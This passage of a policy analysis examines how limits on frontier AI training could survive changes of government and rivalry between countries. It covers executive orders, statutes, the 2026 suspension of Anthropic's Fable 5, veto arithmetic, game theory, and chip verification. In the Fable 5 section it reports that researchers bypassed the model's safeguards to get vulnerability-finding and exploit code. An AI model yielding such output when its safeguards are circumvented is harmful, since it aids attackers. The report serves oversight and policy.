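But a ten-year delay before a rule takes effect would leave companies free to train what they liked in the meantime, so the delay would be useless to anyone who expects a catastrophe within the decade. It also wouldn't make a company less certain about how the rule would affect it if the company thinks the first to build a powerful enough AI will stay ahead for good.

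A long horizon does less to help people agree if the rule starts immediately, because companies can predict the early years fairly well and may care most about them. A fixed compute ceiling adds another kind of uncertainty, because its effect changes as algorithms improve. That might make agreement easier, but people would be agreeing to a rule without knowing what it will forbid.

Leaving company names out of a rule helps only if the rule could later apply to other companies. A limit on dangerous capabilities would cover any developer whose model had them, including a start-up unknown today. A rule with a high enough revenue threshold would mostly keep covering the same few companies.

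These measures do little to resolve disagreement over facts. Two people can be equally unsure of their future interests and still disagree about whether AI might kill everyone. Buchanan and Tullock expect discussion to resolve differences of opinion about how a rule would work, which seems optimistic in this case.

Disagreement can help, though, if the rule depends on future evidence. Suppose the ceiling must go up if the leading models pass a set of safety tests and down if they fail. An optimist who is 90% sure the models will pass expects a higher ceiling, and a pessimist who is 90% sure they will fail expects a lower one, so both can accept the rule. But both would have to trust the tests, and the pessimist would also have to believe that a dangerous model would fail them before it did any damage.

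Some companies would still expect to lose, and the usual remedy is compensation. Brennan and Buchanan use land reform to show how this can fail. Everyone may agree that breaking up large estates would make a country richer, which would leave enough to pay the landowners for their consent. But the people who would benefit may refuse to pay because they think the landowners never deserved the land. Taxpayers might feel the same about paying AI companies for idle data centers.

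Lawmakers could instead exempt existing models, which would cost taxpayers nothing. But the exemption would leave today's leading companies with models that no newcomer could lawfully match. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, quote the political scientist Barry Weingast, who notes that important groups often get rules biased in their favor in exchange for joining a pact, and that others accept those rules for pragmatic reasons.

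### Whether consent is enough, and who enforces the rule

Munger and Vanberg call the complaint about the status quo a serious challenge, but they reply that those who make it have to offer another "measuring stick" for which changes are legitimate. Buchanan doubted that anyone could find one other than people's agreement. He also required unanimity only for choosing basic rules, and The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) explains that he did not expect people to choose it for everyday political decisions. Following Brennan and Buchanan, Munger and Vanberg also argue for stability because people use rules to predict what others will do, and every change makes those predictions less reliable.

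The reply is weakest when the starting point is unjust. *Rules and Reason*, a book on constitutional economics, points out that virtually no one questioned slavery three hundred years ago, and that even Locke invested in slaves. Abolition made slaveholders worse off, and a rule requiring their consent would have let them block it, though nobody would now count their refusal as a good reason to keep slavery.

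The present lack of a ceiling doesn't rest on everyone's consent either, because the people who would suffer from an AI accident never agreed to go without one. An AI company could answer that a ceiling would also take away a freedom without its consent, so this argument does not settle which default is right.

A limit meant to last for decades also binds people who had no part in choosing it. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan admits that his account of a social contract strictly applies only to a community whose members live forever.

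Enforcement is the larger gap. Brennan and Buchanan concede that a government may not willingly stay within its limits once it has power. They call such a government illegitimate, but calling it that does not stop it from exceeding the limits.

One answer is to make violations physically difficult. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) proposes this for AI systems that run buildings. An independent checker between the AI and the equipment would block forbidden commands, and the most important rules would be the hardest to amend. Ghoroghi acknowledges that the checker could make mistakes and that someone would have to govern it, so the proposal doesn't settle who ultimately enforces the rules.

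If Congress creates the seven-member board by ordinary statute, a later Congress can pass another statute to abolish it or to let four members raise the ceiling instead of five.

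## How a national limit survives changes of government

A president can restrict AI companies with a single order, and the next president can cancel it just as fast. A statute takes far longer to pass but is harder to repeal. People who want a limit to last for decades therefore often have to choose between an order they could get now and a statute that might last beyond the next election.

### Who can undo each kind of limit

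| Legal form in the United States | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone | The same day |
| Agency rule | The agency, Congress or a court | Often a year or more, but weeks if Congress cancels a new rule |
| Statute | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses without the president | Months at best |
| Decision of an independent agency | A majority of its members, or Congress | Often one to three years |
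| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of both houses and 38 states | Usually years, if at all |

To withdraw a rule, an agency must generally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Regulatory delay across administrations* calls this "no easy task". It adds that President Trump's first-term order to repeal two rules for every new one slowed new rules but produced few mass repeals.

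New rules are easier to overturn than older ones. Noll and Revesz (2019) describe how an incoming president of the other party traditionally halts unfinished rules, and how the first Trump administration also attacked finished rules from as far back as 2015. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, simple majorities in both houses can cancel a recent rule if the president signs the resolution. Congress had done this once before 2017 and did it 16 times in Trump's first term. Revesz told NYU Law that a president "might need reelection to actually leave a regulatory mark".

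An independent agency has several members with fixed terms. If a seven-member AI board had seven-year terms and one seat came open each year, a new president would normally need four years to appoint a majority. But fixed terms protect the members more than their decisions. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission adopted net-neutrality rules that stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic. *Administrative States* lists these rules among the policies that the next administration withdrew. The commission adopted new rules in 2024, and an appeals court struck them down in January 2025. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued, so fixed terms may delay a president less than they once did.

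Even a constitutional amendment can be repealed. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the making and sale of alcohol from January 1920. Congress proposed its repeal in February 1933, when the government badly needed tax revenue, and enough states had ratified the repeal by December.

### An AI order that lasted 448 days

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing the most capable models. The companies had to disclose:

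- current and planned training runs
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of tests in which experts tried to get dangerous behavior out of the model

The order set compute thresholds for reporting but did not cap compute. Until the department wrote better criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a capacity above 10^20 operations a second, which is enough to reach 10^26 in under 12 days at full speed.

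The order drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about securing supplies for national defense. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports regular, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He needed no vote, hearing or public consultation to do so. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order among 78 items and gives no reason specific to AI. Trump also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders.

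The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. But Trump's order only invites companies to submit models for review.

### A suspension that lasted 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general use. On 12 June the company received an order to cut off foreign nationals' access, and it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls, which normally govern what leaves the country, but the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

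Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company later traced the concern to Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the danger look small, but if the claim is right, attackers could get most of what the order withheld elsewhere.

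Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but that also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for tests. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited these commitments in his 30 June letter lifting the controls. He also reserved the right to reimpose them.

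The formal limit lasted 18 days, but the threat of another gave the government continuing influence over Anthropic's releases. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors would worry about officials switching off the company's models at will. Officials could also use such a power for purposes other than safety. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

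Anthropic said during the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Its later draft bill would let only a federal judge suspend a model and would bar other agencies from doing so, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* That clause would rule out a repeat of the June order.

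### Why presidential action is less stable

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) argues that presidents increasingly regulate the economy directly, using broad powers over emergencies, trade and defense. One of its examples is the AI reporting duties Biden imposed. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, courts review such action less strictly than agency rules, and the president does not have to consult the public first. The paper concludes that such regulation is less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

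These rules are unstable because a successor can remove them as easily as they were made. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) apply this argument to the June suspension. They add that the White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit a release, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They want Congress to pass a statute and set up an expert agency.

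Presidential action can last if later presidents find it useful. When the White House reported the end of Biden's AI order, it noted that the emergency President Obama declared over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015 was still in force. The emergency over Iran has been in force since 1979. Presidential action is most likely to be reversed when the parties disagree about it, as they currently do about a binding limit on AI.

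### Why one Congress cannot bind the next

A statute is harder to cancel, but Congress cannot make it permanent. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature cannot reduce the powers of the next. The usual justification is that voters in 2036 have as much right to make law as voters in 2026, and some of them had no vote when the earlier law passed.

Suppose an AI statute provided that Congress could repeal its ceiling only by a two-thirds vote. A later majority could repeal that provision and then the ceiling, or both in one bill. Britain tried something similar in 2011 with a law that generally required two-thirds of the House of Commons to call an early election. In October 2019 the government could not get two-thirds, so Parliament passed a short law by ordinary majority and held the election in December.

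Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* that the Constitution doesn't forbid a legislature from binding its successors, and that doing so can be good policy. But a drafter who relied on their view would be taking a large risk.

Congress can at least use contracts to make it expensive for a later Congress to reverse a policy. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after a 1989 law broke contractual promises that regulators had made to savings banks. In AI, such contracts would more naturally protect companies than the public, because it is companies that sign contracts with the government. A company with a contractual right to train large models could claim damages if Congress later imposed a ceiling.

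### What keeps ordinary laws in force

Statutes often survive because repeal needs the consent of several people or bodies, called veto points in political science, that rarely agree. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 40% chance of favoring repeal in any two-year Congress, and that their views are independent. All three would favor repeal in 6.4% of Congresses, so a statute would have a 37% chance of lasting 15 Congresses, or 30 years. An executive order with a 40% chance of revocation at the start of each new presidential term would have a 3% chance of surviving seven of them.

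These figures overstate how durable the statute is, because one party often controls the House, the Senate and the presidency at once. But most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a bare majority usually can't repeal a law.

A budget measure can pass the Senate without 60 votes, and Congress can use one to take away a limit's force without repealing it. In December 2017 Congress cut the tax penalty for lacking health insurance to zero but left the requirement to have insurance on the books. An AI ceiling would likewise stop being binding if the penalty for exceeding it were cut to $0.

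Inspectors also need money. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw funds from the Federal Reserve so that the agency would not depend on yearly budget votes. In 2025 a new majority cut the maximum the agency could draw by almost half. If an AI agency were funded by fees from AI companies, a later Congress could cut its funding too, and the agency would also lose income if the companies shrank.

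A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, so veto points that would otherwise help block repeal can block renewal instead. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents never needed a majority for repeal. A sunset clause may still be worth accepting if the law can't pass without one, or if legislators expect to know more later.

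In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik (2008) followed American reforms after they passed and found that a strong start did not guarantee that a reform would last. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and removed many special exemptions. Its benefits were spread thinly across the public, while each industry that had lost an exemption had a strong reason to ask for it back. Congress gradually added new exemptions.

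Airline deregulation fared better. Congress passed it in 1978 and closed the agency that had controlled fares and routes at the end of 1984. By then airlines had bought planes and built networks suited to open competition, and some low-cost carriers had grown because of deregulation. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it breaks up the old arrangements and people invest in the new ones.

A limit on AI would at first have no group of beneficiaries to defend it, because the people it saved from a disaster wouldn't know it had saved them. Lawmakers could create supporters by licensing evaluators, whose income would depend on the law, or by issuing tradable permits for training compute. Congress used tradable permits in 1990 to cap sulfur dioxide from power plants, and that cap is still law. A company that had paid $200 million for compute permits would object if the government issued more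 and their price fell. But a cap on total compute would not stop a rich company from buying enough permits for one enormous training run, so the law would still need a ceiling for each model.

A later government can also misuse a durable agency. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models governments that use AI in administration and finds that standard review procedures can help a later, hostile government learn what it can get away with. Detailed AI safety rules might have a similar effect if a successor used them to favor its allies.

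### Rules that people enforce for their own reasons

A rule is self-enforcing if the people with the power to break it expect to be worse off if they do, so it needs no enforcer above them.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) applies this idea to England after the revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend them money, and Charles II suspended payments to many of his lenders in 1672. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation, and the government's lenders had allies there. A king who cheated them could expect to lose his tax revenue and perhaps, like James II, his throne. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate it paid fell from about 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

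Researchers dispute whether the new rules made borrowing cheaper. Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688. Even if North and Weingast are right about the mechanism, lenders may have needed to see a generation of good behavior before they trusted the government.

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, Weingast (1997) asks when citizens will act together against a ruler who breaks the rules. In an invented AI example of this reasoning, a president wants to exempt a favored company from a compute ceiling. Rival companies and worried voters would each lose 3 from the exemption. Each group loses 1 if it protests, and the president backs down only if both do.

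- If both protest, each loses 1.
- If one protests alone, it loses 4.
- A group that stays silent loses 3.

Each group should protest only if it thinks the chance that the other will join in is above one-third. If there were three such groups, and the president backed down only if all three protested, each would need to think that each of the others had about a 58% chance or more of joining in.

A clear rule makes people more confident that others will act when it is broken. Everyone can see that a run of 10^26 operations breaks a statute forbidding runs above 10^25, but if the statute forbids "unreasonable risk", each group may wonder whether the others see a violation. This argument for a fixed number holds even if the number is a poor measure of danger. But frequent revisions to keep up with better algorithms would make it harder to tell an update from a violation.

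The president can also divide voters from companies. In Weingast's account, a ruler may keep one group's support by sharing the gains from mistreating another. Companies that would oppose an exemption for a competitor would support an exemption for every company, leaving voters to protest alone. Competing companies may therefore be good at policing special favors but no help against a general repeal.

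### How long limits have lasted

Constitutions are countries' most heavily protected rules, but most don't last long. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) estimates that those written since 1789 typically last about 19 years. If the risk of ending were the same every year, a typical constitution would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching 30 years.

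*The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, found that constitutions last longer if many groups took part in writing them, if they are detailed, and if they are reasonably easy to amend. The last finding suggests that making an AI limit hard to change may not be enough to protect it, because people who can't amend a rule may replace the whole system instead. Wars and coups also end constitutions, however well drafted.

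The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 set yearly ceilings on the US federal deficit, with automatic spending cuts if the forecast deficit exceeded them. In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the trigger for the cuts because it gave the decision to an official whom Congress could remove. Congress repaired the trigger in 1987 but also raised the ceilings.

| Fiscal year | 1985 target, billions | 1987 target, billions | Actual deficit, billions |
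|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $172 | | $221 |
| 1987 | $144 | | $150 |
| 1988 | $108 | $144 | $155 |
| 1989 | $72 | $136 | $153 |
| 1990 | $36 | $100 | $221 |
| 1991 | $0 | $64 | $269 |

The cuts depended on forecasts, so officials could avoid them by making optimistic assumptions. Congress also moved payments, such as a military payday, from one fiscal year to another. By late 1990 a weak economy and the cost of rescuing savings banks had made the required cuts larger than either party would accept. Congress replaced the targets with limits on its own decisions, namely caps on annual spending and a requirement to pay for new tax cuts and benefits. Those limits worked better and lasted until 2002, though Congress evaded the caps more often once the budget was in surplus.

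Germany put its debt brake in the constitution in 2009. It limits the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament may suspend it in an emergency, and did so from 2020 to 2023 because of the pandemic and then the energy crisis. In November 2023 the constitutional court stopped the government from moving 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. A budget dispute then helped bring down the governing coalition.

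After Germany's election of February 2025, parties opposed to a planned increase in defense borrowing were about to hold more than a third of the seats, enough to block a constitutional amendment. On 18 March, the outgoing parliament voted to loosen the debt brake, with 513 votes, 24 more than it needed. The amendment exempted most defense spending above 1% of GDP and allowed a 500 billion euro fund for infrastructure. The two-thirds requirement had protected the brake for 16 years, but parties that had defended the brake weeks earlier changed their views because they doubted American military protection.

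The limit on embryo research has lasted longer. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that nobody should grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament wrote this limit into criminal law in 1990 and created an authority to license and inspect the laboratories. Several other countries adopted the same limit.

For its first 25 years, Britain's 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab restrained almost nobody, because scientists could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days. The main international society of stem cell researchers dropped its blanket prohibition in 2021, and in November 2024 the British licensing authority backed an extension to 28 days, which only Parliament can enact. The 1990 Act also does not clearly cover the embryo-like structures that researchers can build from stem cells.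 The rule has therefore been seriously tested only since 2016, and pressure to change it began within five years.

The more successful limits generally restricted something that the people bound by them could control. A laboratory can stop on day 14 and Congress can refuse to pass a spending bill, but it could not guarantee the size of the deficit. By this standard, a ceiling on training compute is better designed than a ban on reaching a certain capability, because a developer can stop a run at a chosen number of operations. It also helps if violations are easy to see and the rule can be relaxed in an emergency. But the embryo rule also placed little burden on scientists for 26 years, while an AI ceiling below the current frontier would burden companies heavily from the first day.

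Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, because three yes-or-no features make eight combinations. The choice of cases also affects the answer. Writers remember the embryo rule because it lasted and Gramm-Rudman-Hollings because it failed. Adding alcohol prohibition and the weapons ban would make limits look less durable, while adding the sulfur cap would make them look more durable.

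In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) tracked a full list of the federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. A program was more likely to die when the party makeup of the current Congress differed from that of the Congress that created it. The sample consists mostly of spending programs, whose beneficiaries have a financial reason to defend them, so a limit on an industry could be more fragile.

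### Getting a limit through the next Congress

The hurdles that would make an AI limit hard to repeal now make one hard to pass. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many bills on AI and data centers. ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) reports that House leaders are putting healthcare first, so the AI bills will compete with other business for time.

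Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He has since written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Sanders thinks Trump could still be persuaded, saying "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

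If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants strict limits on AI, counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. On those figures, and with every Democrat in favor:

| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 56 | 250 |
| Republicans needed to pass a bill | 4, to end debate | 0 |
| Republicans needed to override a veto | 11 of 44 | 40 of 185 |

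About a quarter of Republican senators and a fifth of Republican House members would have to defy the president. But Democrats are unlikely to be unanimous. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that they differ over licensing, liability and taxes. If five Democratic senators opposed a compute ceiling, its supporters would need 16 Republican senators, more than a third of those in the chamber.

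There is some sign that the parties can cooperate. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and data center costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That is more than two-thirds, but the bill does not restrict AI models. In an exit poll that MeriTalk cites, 65% of Democratic voters and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Wiblin expects that, to attract enough votes, a strong AI bill would have to be watered down until it was not especially useful.

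Supporters could instead attach a limit to a bill that the president badly wants to sign, such as the annual defense authorization or a law funding the government. When Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The bill included a national AI research program and the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to tell the Treasury who owned them.

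Congress had passed that Act over a veto with large majorities, but in March 2025, after Trump had returned to office, the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. This removed most of the Act's effect in a few weeks. An AI limit passed the same way would need to leave officials less room for exemptions and give someone outside the government a right to sue.

A clause in a funding law usually expires with the law after a year, but Congress can keep renewing it. Since 1996, Congress has renewed a ban on federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. A similar clause could stop agencies from buying AI from any company that trained a model above a set limit. It would bind only companies that valued federal contracts enough to comply, and one failed renewal would end it.

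Opponents can use the same bills. In 2025, supporters of blocking state AI laws tried to do so through a budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99 to 1. They then tried to add it to the defense bill and failed again. A president may also prefer a lapse in funding to the clause. The government shut down for 35 days in 2018–19 and for 43 days in 2025, so neither party can assume the other will give in.

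Narrower measures are more likely to pass. The National Law Review gives the best odds to children's online safety and chip export controls, and Wiblin suggests rules to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights. He would also use a funding bill to expand the Commerce Department's AI testing center. None of these would cap training, though a well-staffed testing center would make a later limit easier to enforce. Without any new law, the Senate can reject nominees and both houses can question company staff under oath.

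Wiblin thinks a veto-proof majority for a serious slowdown will probably require another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face break-in, and he wants people to draft legislation before it comes. Drafting early would also help the limit last. Congress might accept a very strict ceiling in the weeks after a disaster, but public attention would fade long before the companies stopped lobbying. A bill written in advance could already contain the funding, the right to sue and the limits on exemptions that Congress might leave out in a hurry.

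## How a limit holds between rival countries

Even a statute that no later Congress wanted to repeal would come under pressure if foreign companies could train larger models than American companies could. Most of the world's leading models come from the United States and China, so a limit in either country depends heavily on what the other does.

### What it costs to go first

The Trump administration argues that the United States has to stay ahead of China. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters in November 2026. SI stands for superintelligence, his administration's new name for AI in general. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the best defense against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to remain at the frontier.

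People who want a limit agree that the American lead is short. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States might be able to pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expect that a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere.

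Catching up would take longer if, as AI Futures argues, weaker American models left Chinese companies less to copy. Suppose the lead is six months and half of Chinese companies' progress comes from copying. If American companies stop advancing, Chinese companies move at half speed and need 12 months to catch up. If four-fifths of their progress comes from copying, they need 30 months. These shares are invented, and the real share would fall as the gap closed. If Chinese companies copied nothing, a single delay of 60 to 90 days would shorten a six-month lead by a third to a half.

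Lifland and colleagues treat domestic limits as a first step and want an international agreement as early as possible. They cite a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps, after embedded evaluators and an agreement among companies in democracies. He questions how far such coordination is possible, partly because compliance is hard to verify.

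The Nvidia H200 is the most advanced chip that American export controls let Chinese buyers get under license, and Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If he is right, the United States could accept a longer delay than the six-month estimate suggests. But the controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which foreigners would find harder to monitor.

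### When mutual restraint can hold

Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two countries separately decide whether to respect a limit or race ahead. Each country gets:

- T if it cheats while the other respects the limit
- R if both respect it
- P if both race

A country does best by racing while its rival respects the limit, and worst by respecting the limit while its rival races. If the two countries choose only once, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that both respect the limit.

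Restraint can hold if they expect to keep playing. Suppose each country respects the limit until it catches the other cheating, and then races for good. Let δ, a number below 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one, and suppose it takes k periods to detect cheating. A country that always respects the limit gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheater gets T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Respecting the limit is at least as good if:

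δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 in his computer tournaments around 1980. With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, so δ has to be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period and at least 0.89 if it takes six.

A decisive lead in AI might be worth far more than 5. If T is 50, the right-hand side is 47/49, or about 0.96. The table shows how quickly inspectors would have to catch a cheater if each period is a month and δ is 0.99. At that monthly δ, a government values next year about 11% less than this one.

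| Gain from cheating alone (T) | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest detection time that keeps restraint worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 68 months |
| 50 | 0.96 | 4 months |
| 500 | 0.996 | Less than one month |

The formula also assumes that the other country can still race once it discovers the cheating. If the lead is already too large to challenge, the cheater keeps getting T forever, and no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile. Inspectors would have to find a violation early enough for the other country to respond before the lead became decisive.

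A limit is harder to sustain between countries when it is weakly protected against repeal at home. If one of the two countries has a 2% chance each month of withdrawing for domestic reasons, future cooperation is worth less, and the effective δ falls from 0.99 to about 0.97. With T = 5, the longest tolerable detection time drops from 68 months to 22. A treaty that is hard for one country to repeal therefore gives the other more reason to comply.

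Governments can also use sanctions to lower a cheater's payoff after detection. If sanctions reduced that payoff, P, from 1 to −45, the right-hand side for T = 50 would fall back to about 0.5, though the countries imposing them would suffer too.

Fear of the technology could deter cheating more than sanctions do. Suppose a country believes that cheating gives it a 90% chance of gaining 50 and a 10% chance of losing control of its AI and suffering a loss of 500. Cheating is then worth −5 on average, so the country should respect the limit even if nobody is watching. If it puts the chance of disaster at 1%, cheating is worth 44.5, nearly as much as the 50 it would be worth with no risk. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues depends on leaders becoming more worried. They admit that neither government is worried enough to accept it, but believe leaders would act if they understood the danger.

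False alarms are another problem if countries respond to cheating by resuming the race permanently. If inspectors had a 1% chance each month of wrongly accusing a country that complied, the agreement would have about a 30% chance of lasting ten years. A treaty needs a way to check a suspicion, such as a short-notice inspection, before anyone retaliates.

### Verifying compute

Inspectors would begin by counting chips, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Scher and colleagues propose tracking every new chip from the factory to a registered data center.

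For chips already in use, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips from 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction.

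Inspectors could compare the register with factory and sales records. If the records showed 3 million chips and the register listed only 2.9 million, inspectors would know to look for the missing 100,000. But if the records were accurate only to within 1%, a country could leave 30,000 chips off the register without creating a suspicious gap.

Inspectors could then monitor what the registered chips do by working on site, installing tamper-proof cameras, and measuring power use, heat and network traffic. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while chips that answer users' questions can work in smaller groups. The draft treaty would therefore allow inspectors to restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could serve users but not train a large model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would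 have to switch them off.

Companies would also declare their permitted training runs in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the operations required. Inspectors could save copies of the model during training, repeat randomly chosen parts of the run, and check whether the results match. If a company had falsified 5% of the parts, inspectors who repeated 60 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified part.

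Rerunning the work a company declared does not show that it did nothing else, so inspectors would also have to account for all the time the chips were running. They would see trade secrets, although the draft forbids them to remove data or storage devices. Chips that securely reported their own use would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think good versions are two to five years away.

Chips that are never registered are a greater danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each if it could get the chips, and therefore recommends tracking chips rather than data centers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

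At the speed they assume, a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s would need:

- just over 2 days for a run of 10^24 operations
- 23 days for 10^25
- nearly 8 months for 10^26
- more than 6 years for 10^27, roughly the size of today's largest runs

Enforcing a low ceiling on training compute depends almost entirely on counting chips, because a secret run could finish before anyone noticed the data center. A ceiling near today's frontier gives inspectors more time, unless a state connects many hidden clusters. Ten such clusters working together could finish a run of 10^27 operations in about 8 months.

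*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several overlapping methods to find hidden clusters, including suppliers' records, infrared satellite images and inspections of suspect sites. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could expose a project even if a state split it among small sites. If four methods each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a project within a year, the combined chance would be 87%. In practice it would be lower, because a state careful enough to defeat one method would probably have prepared for the others.

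Research is harder to monitor than chips because a better algorithm needs no factory and gives off no heat. If the compute required for a given capability fell to a third every year, the limit of 16 unregistered chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to remain as strict. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so officials could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. But a government that wanted to cheat could secretly employ a few hundred of these researchers, and it would control what the others told inspectors.

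### MIRI's halt and AI Futures' slowdown

MIRI's draft divides training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, no permission is necessary.
- Further training of models that already exist may use at most 10^23.

The draft's ceiling on training compute is a tenth of the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took three times as much compute as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a bigger one, possibly for decades.

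The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts only when all its members agree. In an emergency, the head of its technical staff could change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which either country could veto the change. The veto stops either country from loosening the limits alone, but it also lets either country block a tightening that better algorithms have made necessary, even if that country found the algorithms.

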